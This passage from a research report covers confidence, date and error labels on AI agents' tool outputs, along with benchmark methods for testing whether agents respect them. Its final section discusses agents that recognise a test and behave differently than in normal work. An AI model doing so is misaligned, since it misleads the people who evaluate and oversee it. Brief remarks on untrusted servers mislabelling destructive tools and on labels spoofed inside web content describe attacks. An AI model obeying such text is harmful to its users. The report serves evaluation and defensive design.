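The tool's server supplies all of these, and none of them expresses confidence or verification. Two could mislead an agent that saw them. A `priority` of 0.9 looks like a confidence score but means only that the content is important. A `resultType` of "complete" means the call has finished, so a server could return half the rows of a revenue table and still correctly send "complete" and an error flag of "false".

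The `isError` flag covers only some failures. For example, if a tool rejects a travel date for being in the past, the server sets the flag to `true` and adds a message, which the client should show to the model. Unknown tools, malformed requests and server faults instead produce a protocol error, which the client may show to the model but doesn't have to. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, which documents one of the software libraries, describes a protocol error as a response that the model never sees. In that design, the harness needs another way to tell the agent that its call failed.

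The flag also does not show whether a fault is temporary or permanent, which matters because the agents in Woo and colleagues' study often chose the wrong response to an error. Adobe goes beyond the standard by requiring its tools to send diagnostic information with the flag, and some of its servers add an error code and category.

The Model Context Protocol has two useful rules for resources (files and other data that a server shares), but they don't cover tool results. Its *Resources* (2026) forbids a server from returning an empty list for a resource that does not exist, because the client could not tell a missing resource from an empty one. Sethi and colleagues' model faced this ambiguity when empty results were marked "ok". The July 2026 version also added expiry hints to resources, but tool results, such as a stock count, have no standard expiry time.

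A developer can fill these gaps for a single tool. The inventory tool in the lamp example could return `as_of` and `sites_reporting` as structured data and list both as required in its schema. If the server left out the date, a client that checked the schema would catch the omission. The check would confirm that the date was present and had the right type, but not that it was correct.

The label must also reach the model. MCP recommends that a server repeat its structured data as text, for older clients. If the developer writes a short summary instead, such as "240 lamps in stock", and the harness shows the model only that text, the model won't see the labels.

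### Why clients treat annotations as hints

Tool annotations describe a tool as a whole. They state whether it only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems. The third could prevent the double payment described earlier, since a harness would not retry a payment after a timeout if the annotation marked repeat calls as unsafe. If a developer leaves the annotations out, clients should assume the worst on all four points.

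Clients must also treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can describe a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it could not trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

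The post proposes several questions for judging new annotations, including what a client would do differently because of the annotation and whether it is a hint or a contract. A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong, but a contract is useful only if it is true. The post argues that contracts belong in software that can enforce them. By this test, "estimate, for planning only" would work as a hint, but "safe to pay automatically" would need enforcement.

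The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* (April 2026) lists labels on individual tool outputs as an open question. It also lists a draft proposal by GitHub and OpenAI staff for trust and sensitivity annotations. Developers can already add private fields under a general metadata key, but other developers' clients will not be able to interpret them.

### Which search tools reveal when they fetched a page?

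A fetch time should be one of the easiest labels to supply, because the software that downloads a page has a clock. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) examined whether four companies' search tools supply one. Between September and November 2026, they put pages with unguessable codes on their own web servers, asked each service about them, and compared the answers with the servers' logs. They also asked about public pages that change often.

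Only Anthropic's developer API returned a fetch time. Google's did not, nor did OpenAI's or xAI's, which the researchers reached through an intermediary. No service showed the fetch time to its end users.

The missing times matter because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep copies of pages and reuse them to answer other customers. For public numbers that change every few seconds or minutes, such as the length of a blockchain, OpenAI's answers were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. Google's were almost always current. Anthropic, the only company that supplied the label, had the oldest copies. On 90 frequently changing homepages, 65 per cent of its answers came from a copy more than an hour old, and 7 per cent from one more than a week old. A developer could read those ages from the label and ask for a fresh fetch, an option that Chen and colleagues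 did not find for OpenAI or xAI.

A label needs to give the time when the tool fetched the copy used in the answer, which may not be the latest copy. After OpenAI's tool had fetched the new version of a page, about 60 per cent of its follow-up answers still gave the old content. A label with the time of the latest fetch would have made those answers look current.

Error flags need dates as well. After the researchers repaired a test page that had failed, Anthropic's tool did not fetch it again during the test, which ran for up to about 11 hours, and kept reporting the page as broken. xAI's tool had a different fault. It read only the first half megabyte of a long page and did not tell the user that the result was partial.

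### A format with a confidence score

In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) propose a fuller format, the Normalized Tool Contract, which they use in a business system with 85 tools. An MCP server could send this format as structured data.

In one example, an agent asks for overdue maintenance tickets "at downtown". The tool first matches "downtown" to the Downtown Branch, with a match score of 0.97. It then returns a one-sentence answer (three open tickets, two of them overdue) and a reference to each ticket. It adds a confidence score of 0.92, the evidence for the answer, and a flag for whether the agent needs confirmation before going on. It also suggests next actions, such as escalating the two overdue tickets to a manager.

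The tool's author chooses an initial confidence score, and the system adjusts it using the tool's record:

score = 0.3 × author's figure + 0.7 × success rate over the last 100 calls

If the author's figure is 0.9 and the tool has succeeded in 60 of its last 100 calls, the score is 0.27 + 0.42 = 0.69. That is just under 0.7, the score below which the agent has to choose between possible matches.

Pan and Hou describe the adjustment as Bayesian, but in Bayesian updating the author's opinion would carry less weight as evidence accumulated. Here its weight stays at 0.3, so a tool with an initial figure of 0.9 that succeeds 60 per cent of the time keeps a score of 0.69 indefinitely. The author can raise the score above the threshold, to 0.702, by changing the initial figure to 0.94. With an initial figure of 1, a tool would pass with a success rate of about 57 per cent.

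A larger problem is that the formula gives each tool a single score, so it has the same weakness as the tool that marks every output 0.8. Pan and Hou's sample outputs do have different scores, but one is 0.99, above the highest adjusted score they report for any tool (0.95). Those scores must come from somewhere else, and Pan and Hou write in their limitations section that tool authors still assign confidence scores.

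Pan and Hou checked the scores against real outcomes by having people judge 20 completed tasks. The calibration error was 0.087, or about 9 points. This estimate is very uncertain because, with only 20 tasks, changing the outcome of one would move overall accuracy by 5 points.

They also report that tools with scores above 0.8 succeeded 91 per cent of the time and those with scores below 0.6 succeeded 48 per cent of the time. They give no sample size, though a rate that rounds to 48 per cent requires a sample of at least 21. Some of the gap may come from how the adjusted score is calculated, because past success makes up 70 per cent of it.

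MiniMax-M2.7 completed 44 of 50 tasks with the new tools and 32 with conventional ones. The labels may have contributed little to this improvement, because the new tools also accepted descriptions such as "downtown branch" in place of exact identification codes, and errors from invented codes fell from 14 to 2. A drawback is that the fuller outputs averaged 320 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), compared with 80 for a plain result.

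### Stating what a confidence score is about

c4tz (2026), in *MARC*, addresses a different weakness of confidence scores, which is that an agent may not know what a score refers to. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, the form in which people submit ideas to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. Version 02, from May 2026, is an individual submission with the intended status "Informational". It has no standing as a standard, and its stated expiry date was 4 November 2026.

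A MARC record rates confidence as low, medium or high and must include a "confidence target", which specifies whether the rating applies to an answer, to the suitability of answering directly, or to the chosen action. The record also names the main source of uncertainty and exactly one action. Low confidence alone does not determine the action. If evidence is missing, the system should usually retrieve more, and if the request is ambiguous, it should ask the user.

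A confidence target, which states what a score applies to, might have helped Vinod and colleagues' agents, which kept rewriting drafts because of a low score for the model's memory. It would not have prevented the error about Peyton Manning's team, because both scores were for answers, but about different years. The draft reports no experiment on whether models make better decisions with such records. It warns that one system's "high" may not mean the same as another's, and that a record is an assertion, not proof.

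### Rules that the harness enforces

All the labels so far depend on the model to interpret them. The harness can instead read the label and apply a fixed rule. Suppose the shop's developer decides that stock counts expire after seven days. On 3 December, the harness checks the date of the count, 12 November, and rejects the count because it is 21 days old. The agent never sees the figure of 240, so it cannot adopt it.

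Gao, Gorskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Data Facts*, tested a rule for rejecting outdated data. In their format, the dataset's provider also publishes a short document stating when the data was last updated and how many seconds it stays valid. The receiving software calculates the data's age and rejects the data if it is older than that limit. Wrong decisions due to outdated data fell from 37.6 per cent of requests without the rule to 8.8 per cent with it.

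The paper reports that the rule caught 76.6 per cent of outdated data, but its own table gives a different figure. The table counts 312 outdated datasets rejected and 44 accepted, which would be a detection rate of 312/356, or 87.6 per cent. It also counts 144 current datasets accepted and none rejected. If the 312 and the 144 are in each other's place, every figure fits:

| | Rejected | Accepted |
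|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | 144 | 44 |
| Current data | 0 | 312 |

The detection rate is then 144/188, or 76.6 per cent. Of the 500 datasets, the software would have accepted all 188 outdated ones (37.6 per cent) without the rule and 44 (8.8 per cent) with it. The headline result therefore seems to be right and the table wrong.

Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to data that changed before its validity period ended. That explanation makes it surprising that the error rate was the same for limits of 60, 300 and 600 seconds, since a longer limit would normally let more outdated data through. The timing of updates in the test may have varied with the limit. If so, the figures would not show which limit to choose.

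Another limitation is that the error rate counts only outdated data that the software accepted. All 144 rejections therefore count as successes, although each left the requester without data, and a rule that rejected everything would have had no errors. In practice, a rejection helps only if the agent can get newer data or tell the user that it has none.

This experiment tested software that compares two times. The paper names no language model for it, and the result does not show whether a model that read "valid for 600 seconds" would reject the data by itself. A separate part of the study compared GPT-5-nano's answers with and without access to a database, but it did not measure the effect of an expiry label.

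The format's second automatic check is a checksum, a short code that the receiving software can recalculate from the data. It caught every corrupted dataset, even when only 1 per cent of the data was corrupt, while software without the check caught none. A checksum detects only changes made after the provider calculated the code, so a stock count that was already wrong would pass.

### What fixed rules cannot cover

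A harness can enforce only rules that someone has specified in advance. If it rejects counts more than seven days old, it would still accept yesterday's count even if a hotel had bought every lamp this morning. It would also reject a three-week-old count when the manager only wanted to know whether the shop usually holds tens of lamps or hundreds. An agent that understood the question could use the old count and mention its date.

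Fixed confidence thresholds have a similar problem, because the right threshold depends on how sure the agent already is, as in the two-answer example from the first section. If the scores are accurate and the harness withholds every output scoring below 0.7, an agent with no idea of the answer would lose useful evidence from a tool that is right 65 per cent of the time. But an agent that is already 90 per cent sure would still receive an output scoring 0.75 and would have to decide not to follow it.

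Rules can also fail in cases their authors forgot. Pan and Hou's harness raises the risk level of an action if, for example, it affects more than ten items or another brand in the same company. High-risk actions need a person's approval. Over four weeks, the harness unnecessarily raised the risk level of 23 of 1,247 actions (1.8 per cent). One involved a headquarters manager whose new role lacked the setting that permits work across brands. Better records of enforcement do not solve this problem. The Agentic AI Foundation describes software that checks every tool call against a written policy and signs a record of the result, but it notes that the record does not prove the policy is the right one.

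Some rules don't depend on the agent's judgement. Pan and Hou's tools require a unique key with every action that changes data. If an agent sends the same key again within 24 hours, the tool returns the first result and does not repeat the action. An agent that mistook a payment timeout for a failure could then retry without paying twice.

For labels such as "low reliability", it is less clear whether the harness should enforce a rule or let the model decide. In the earlier example with 100 tool outputs, a harness that withheld everything graded "low" would guarantee that the best of the three policies was followed, however well the agent used labels. An agent that could check the 24 doubtful outputs might do better, but the agents in the labelled search test barely responded to such grades. It therefore makes sense for the harness to enforce rules where the condition is clear and a mistake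 would have serious consequences, and to pass other outputs to the model with their labels attached.

### Design choices that the evidence supports

No experiment has tested a complete labelling scheme built on the choices below, and the support for them varies.

**Labels should have few fields.** In Zerhoudi and colleagues' experiments, dates helped on questions about facts that change, while confidence scores added almost nothing and could distract a model from the dates. Every field also takes up space in the model's context. The question that MCP's maintainers ask about annotations is a good test of whether to include a field. The date and coverage of the lamp count could each lead an agent to query a warehouse again, but a general score of 0.6 would not help it decide what to do.

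**Each label should apply to one claim.** Suppose 90 of the 240 lamps are in Leeds and were counted on 12 November, while the other 150 are in York and Hull and were counted yesterday. If the output gives only the total and the oldest date, the agent has reason to doubt all 240. With a date for each warehouse, it can rely on the 150 and recheck only Leeds. Separate labels are also easier to keep with the right number in a summary, although the studies of handoffs did not test this.

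**Each status should come with a stated action.** In Kumar and Pandey's study, which did not assign notices at random, coding agents narrowed their search more often when a notice of shortened output included advice. Woo and colleagues' agents also handled errors differently when a note beside the user's request described the problem. Where the advice appears also matters because, under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, a tool output has no authority to give instructions. The developer can instead define the statuses in the agent's main instructions, for example "if a count is partial, query the missing warehouses before promising stock", so that the tool output only has to include the word "partial".

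**Tools should keep labels separate from untrusted content.** A model that reads a web page and its label as one text may not be able to tell who wrote the label. MARC recommends keeping control fields apart from user content and accepting only values from a fixed list. A harness could keep them apart by placing its own fields outside the page's text and ignoring any similar fields within it.

Different labels need different authors, because no single party knows everything relevant:

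| Label | Who is best placed to set it |
|---|---|
| Time of fetch | The software that fetched the page |
| Date and coverage of a record | The system that holds the record |
| Error flag | The tool, or the harness if the tool does not respond |
| Reliability score | A separate checker, using past results |
| Action for each status | The agent's developer |

Only the database has a record that two warehouses did not report, so the harness has to rely on it for coverage. The harness does not have to rely on a tool's author for reliability, because it can count how often the tool's outputs proved right. Even a label written by the harness instead of the tool's author can be insufficient, because a page stamped with the correct fetch time can still have false contents.

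## How can one test whether an agent respects labels?

A test must change the label while keeping the tool output the same, for both true and false outputs. Success on ordinary tasks doesn't show whether an agent respects labels, because an agent that copies every output regardless of its label will succeed whenever its tools are right, and one that uses labels well can still fail if, for example, a normally reliable database is wrong.

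### Six conditions

A factorial test tries every combination of output (true or false) and label ("high", "low" or missing), which makes six conditions. Each question should appear in all six, in separate runs. If the shop has 240 lamps, the harness returns 240 once with each label and once without one, then does the same with 310. The label test in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* left out the two conditions in which a true output carries a label.

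The condition without a label provides a baseline, and *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) shows why one is needed. On two grid maps, the models they tested reached the goal in 78.8 per cent of attempts with helpful advice and 3.8 per cent with misleading advice. That gap of 75 percentage points combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. On 96 maps, they also tested models without advice. Command A reached the goal less often with misleading advice than with none, by 18.75 percentage points, and GPT-4.1-mini's success rate fell by 13.54 points.

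Researchers must also know how accurate the labels are. If the six conditions are equally common, half of the "high" labels are on false outputs, and an agent would be right to ignore them. Researchers can fix this by weighting the results. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) gave models a description of a task and stated the probability that it was relevant. When the stated probability was 0.9, the analysis weighted the error with a relevant description by 0.9 and the error with an irrelevant one by 0.1, which made the statement true.

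*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) changed the declared accuracy of a hint on multiple-choice questions while keeping its real accuracy fixed, to isolate the response to the label. The researchers compared this response with the change in belief that Bayes' rule prescribes. A Gemma model and a Qwen model both moved towards the hinted answer even when the prompt declared the source 0 per cent accurate, which makes the hint evidence against that answer.

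Agents may also respond to one phrasing of a label but not another, or doubt a score that comes without an explanation. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) addresses both problems. Its prompts give each source's accuracy as either 95 or 55 per cent, explain that the figure comes from independent checks of past forecasts, and use four different wordings for the source's report.

### Five measures

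Let *M* be the share of runs in which the agent's final answer matches the tool output. *M* is the adoption rate when the output is false and the share of correct answers when it is true.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Label sensitivity | *M*(high) − *M*(low), for the same outputs |
| Discrimination | *M*(true) − *M*(false) |
| False-alarm rate | 1 − *M*(true) |
| Calibration error | Sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × (gap between the group's accuracy and its average stated confidence) |
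| Label propagation | Answers that attach the label to the right claim ÷ answers that report a labelled output |

A test should measure label sensitivity separately for true and false outputs. For example, six models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* adopted 72.4 per cent of false search results when the harness attributed them to Wikipedia and 71.1 per cent when it attributed them to X, so their sensitivity to the change of source on false outputs was 1.3 percentage points.

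When calculating discrimination and the false-alarm rate, evaluators should weight each label by how often it occurs on true and false outputs. The false-alarm rate shows when an agent avoids false outputs by doubting everything. Some false alarms are normal. Agents in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* reported problems in over a quarter of fault-free trials.

For calibration error, each group contains answers with similar stated confidence. Long tasks need a separate calibration error for each stage, because *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* found that averaging over whole runs can hide overconfidence that appears only late. Even when confidence is accurate at each step, the reliability of the whole run also depends on whether errors occur together. If two steps are each right 90 per cent of the time, both are right in 81 per cent of runs when their errors are independent, but in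 90 per cent when the errors always occur together.

Label propagation needs a comparison with unlabelled outputs, where an agent that adds the same caveat to everything would give itself away.

All five measures should count only runs in which the agent received the tool output, because an agent that never saw a label can't have ignored it. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found that agents reported tool results without running any tool in up to 42.5 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

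### Three agents compared

All the numbers in this example are invented. The tool from the earlier training example gives 80 true outputs and 20 false ones. It labels 8 of the true outputs and 16 of the false ones "low" and the rest "high", so 12 labels are wrong. A "high" output is right 95 per cent of the time (72/76) and a "low" one 33 per cent (8/24).

For each combination of truth and label, the agent knows the answer to half the questions for certain. On the other half, it guesses correctly half the time, and its wrong guesses never match the tool's wrong values.

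The first agent ignores the labels and uses every output. The second obeys them, using every "high" output and answering from memory whenever the label is "low". The third weighs them against its own certainty. It keeps any answer it knows for certain, and when it is unsure, it uses "high" outputs but prefers its own guess to "low" outputs.

| Result | Ignores labels | Obeys labels | Weighs labels |
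|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of 100 | 80 | 90 | 92 |
| Correct answers on the 80 true outputs | 80 | 78 | 78 |
| Label sensitivity on false outputs | 0 points | 100 points | 50 points |
| Label sensitivity on true outputs | 0 points | 25 points | 25 points |
| Discrimination | 0 points | 77.5 points | 87.5 points |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| False outputs labelled "high" that it adopts | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

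An ordinary benchmark contains only the 80 true outputs, so the agent that ignores labels would score highest on it. On all 100 outputs, the second and third agents differ by only two successful answers. This difference comes entirely from false outputs labelled "high", where the third agent keeps the answers it knows.

The second agent has the highest label sensitivity, but higher sensitivity is not always better. The third agent's sensitivity is lower because of what it already knows, and a label should not change an answer that the agent knows for certain.

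In the condition without labels, if the tool is right 80 per cent of the time, the third agent should still prefer the tool's output to its own guess. It therefore adopts half of the unlabelled false outputs, the same share as with "high" labels, so only the "low" label changes its behaviour.

Suppose the first agent always states 95 per cent confidence but is right 80 per cent of the time. Its calibration error is 0.15. The second states 95 per cent after a "high" label and 50 per cent after a "low" one. It is right in 75 per cent of the "low" cases, because it knows half of those answers, and its error is about 0.06. The third states 100 per cent when it knows the answer, 95 per cent when it relies on a "high" output and 50 per cent when it guesses, and its error is almost zero.

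This example cannot measure label propagation properly because two of the three agents answer from their own knowledge in the 24 cases where the first agent reports a "low" output. The first agent adds no caveat in those cases and scores zero. A propagation test needs a task that requires the agent to report the output, such as "What stock count does the database list?"

### When mistakes have different costs

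A sensible response to a label also depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose the labels are as accurate as before, and the shop's agent has no independent knowledge of the stock. It can phone the warehouse, and the call costs £10 of staff time and always gives the right count. The agent should phone if the expected loss from relying on the tool is more than £10. The costs are again invented.

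| Use of the count | Cost if wrong | Expected loss, "high" | Expected loss, "low" | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough figure for the manager | £5 | £0.26 | £3.33 | Never phone |
| Order from a regular customer | £100 | £5.26 | £66.67 | Phone only if "low" |
| Contract with a penalty clause | £400 | £21.05 | £266.67 | Always phone |

In the first and last rows, the best policy is the same for both labels. A sensible agent would therefore appear to ignore labels in a test that used only one of those tasks. A good test varies the stakes and records both what the agent does and what it answers.

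### What existing benchmarks can measure

Two benchmarks from 2026 test agents with a wide range of faulty tools. Neither varies a label on otherwise identical outputs.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) adds faults to existing tasks. Its five tool faults are failed calls, incomplete outputs, wrong facts, misleading remarks and irrelevant detail. In one example, the correct record allows an airline passenger one bag. The version with the wrong fact allows three, while the misleading version keeps the correct number and adds that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags. A language model generated the faults with a prompt that the researchers had optimised to make the model o3 fail while leaving the tasks solvable.

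Across 24 models, faults in tools or in users' instructions lowered scores by an average of 20.8 per cent relative to the clean tasks. Tool faults lowered scores more than instruction faults did. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, average success across the paper's main results was about 64 per cent on clean tasks, 56 per cent with faulty instructions and 42 per cent with faulty tools. Of the five tool faults, failed calls lowered scores the most. Some of the detailed figures look unreliable, however, because three models, including the much weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, have identical results in every column for one question set.

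Wang and colleagues also check the steps that led to each answer. A run counts as a success only if the final result is right and no step went wrong because of a fault. This excludes runs that reach the right answer by luck, but it might also penalise an agent that briefly follows a false output and then corrects itself.

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, June 2026) introduces the second benchmark, ToolBench-X. It has 1,106 tasks and five kinds of fault: documentation that no longer matches the tool, requests that get garbled on the way, failed calls, results in an unexpected format, and conflicts between sources. Every task can still be solved despite the faults. The best of 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3 per cent of the tasks, compared with 45.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 41.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

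One of its experiments comes close to a label test. On 200 tasks, five models that had failed received a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools and tried again. Their success rates rose by 25.5 to 35.5 points. When the models got ten more rounds but no explanation, the rates rose by only 3.5 to 11.5 points. Accurate information about a fault therefore seems to help agents a great deal. However, the prompt limited agents without the explanation to one retry per failed tool, so some of the benefit may come from permission to keep trying.

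The hints were also always true, and only agents that had already failed received them, so the experiment cannot show whether a false hint would have misled an agent or whether an agent would have rejected a working tool.

| Measure | AgentNoiseBench | ToolBench-X |
|---|---|---|
| Success lost to each fault | Yes | Partly, since only 200 tasks have clean results |
| Label sensitivity | No | Partly, from true hints after a failure |
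| Discrimination | Not without new scoring of the runs | Not without new scoring of the runs |
| False-alarm rate | Not without new scoring of the clean runs | Not without new scoring of the clean runs |
| Calibration error | No | No |
| Label propagation | No | No, since agents must return a bare value |

Researchers could extend either ToolBench-X or PlanBench-XL. The prompt that generated ToolBench-X's tools asked for confidence and source information where applicable, but Tian and colleagues never varied those fields. Researchers could vary them while keeping everything else the same. PlanBench-XL's agents saw its unreliable tools only with warnings, so researchers would need to test agents on the same tools without the warnings.

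### Tools that did not do what they reported

The factorial test depends on its designers knowing which outputs are true. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) checked that assumption for 34 tools in four agent benchmarks. They compared each tool's description or output with what its code did, and confirmed that seven tools were faulty.

The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on a simulated health-record system. When an agent sends a request to change a record, the software checks the request's format and replies that it was "accepted and executed successfully", but the record never changes. The paper documents this simplification, but the agent gets no notice of it, and the grader accepts the success message as evidence. Published success rates on these tasks, from 0 to 71.33 per cent, therefore measure whether agents sent the right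 request, not whether they changed a record.

A success message for a change that never happened is a false label, and a test of trust that treats it as true will penalize correct doubt. If an agent reads the record back, finds it unchanged and tells the user that the update failed, the test will count a false alarm. Suppose the designers believe that 80 outputs are true, but 8 of them are false success messages. An agent that catches all 8 and accepts the other 72 would have a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, while an agent that believes everything would have a perfect score of zero.

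Graders can also reward the fault. In τ²-bench, a tool for topping up mobile data is supposed to refuse suspended lines, but its check was disabled. Bellibatlu and colleagues added steps to 1,120 tasks that suspended the line before the top-up and restored it afterwards. The benchmark's grader passed all 1,120 runs with the faulty tool and failed all of them once the tool correctly refused. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers this fault, so it may have had little effect on published scores. But a later test that reuses tasks can inherit unreliable tools, and AgentNoiseBench takes tasks from τ²-bench.

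The researchers then examined all 25 AgentDojo tools that they identified as changing data, and at least 5 did not match their descriptions. One was a calendar tool described as removing cancelled events from view, but it left them in the listings. The number of faulty tools may be higher, because the automated checker missed most of the faults that the researchers planted to test it.

Testers can make a label test more reliable by comparing the stored data before and after each call and grading changes from the data instead of the tool's message. If a tool only simulates an action, they should disclose this to the agent in the tool's description.

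### Graders that look for the wrong thing

The simplest way to measure label propagation is to search the agent's answer for the label's exact words. For the lamp query, that might mean searching for "3 of 5". This search would miss "two warehouses have not reported", which passes the label on in different words, and would wrongly accept "3 of 5 warehouses are in the north".

Gurram shows that a word search can grade answers very inaccurately. Many benchmark tasks had a reference text such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describes the task without giving the answer. One grader accepted an agent's answer if it contained certain words from that text. Its agreement with human judges was no better than chance. It gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.4 per cent, while a program that checked the agent's tool calls and the values in its answer gave the same runs 5.6 per cent.

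The measured effect of a fault also depended on the grader. The harness altered one detail of an agent's first request, such as changing the city in a weather query from London to Manchester. The checking program measured a 22.0-point rise in the error rate, a panel of three language models a 2.5-point rise, and the word search a 3.2-point drop. Human judges were also an unreliable standard. They agreed closely with one another, but they had seen only the task descriptions. In the 18 cases where they disagreed with the program, the tools' outputs supported the program in 16 and the judges in none.

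Better graders are based on meaning. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) treats different names for the same kind of failure as equivalent, and its scorer agreed with human annotators on the type of failure in 92.1 per cent of cases. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a language model judged whether an agent had explicitly recognised an error left by earlier work, and had to quote its evidence. The model's judgements matched those of people in 92.2 per cent of 245 runs. This grader measures whether the agent noticed the error, so a separate one would have to check whether the warning reached the user.

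Graders also need to read the right part of the conversation. In a check of *MultiVerse* (2026), the final-answer grader rejected two correct answers, both because the agent had given the answer earlier and left it out of its closing message. An agent might similarly give a warning once and not repeat it. A user who reads the whole conversation would see the warning, but it would not reach a program that receives only the last message.

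Even an accurate grader can distort a small effect if its mistakes depend on the label. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), an automatic scorer matched human judgments on 192 of 200 runs, and all eight mistakes were successes that it marked as failures. Such mistakes barely affect a comparison between labels if they are equally common under each one. But suppose that agents adopt 70 per cent of false outputs whatever the label, and hedge more after a "low" one. If the hedging makes a grader miss an extra 5 per cent of those adoptions, the adoption rate will seem to fall by 3.5 points, which is most of the 4.6-point gap between "low" and "high" grades in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. The judge in that experiment matched human judgments in 98.5 per cent of 200 cases, so it probably did not create the gap. Even so, a label test should report the grader's agreement with human judgments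 separately for each label.

### Agents that recognise the test

An agent may behave differently if it realises someone is testing it. A reliability field that appears on every search result, or a result naming "11" as the German chancellor, could reveal the test. The agent might then look for the trick and reject false outputs it would accept in normal work.

Researchers can check the agent's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 7 for how much awareness of being evaluated a model shows, and it counts tentative remarks such as "this might be a test". Researchers could calculate label sensitivity separately for runs with high and low scores. A difference would be a warning sign, but a low score is weak reassurance, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

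A more direct remedy is to make the test look like normal work. Most outputs should be true, false values should be believable, and labels should use the formats of real tools. A developer could also run part of the test on real, low-stakes requests, by hiding a date or a coverage note in a random sample of them and comparing how the agent acts with and without it. This would show whether the agent responds to labels when there is no test to recognise, but it cannot replace the conditions with false outputs, since nobody should plant those in real work.
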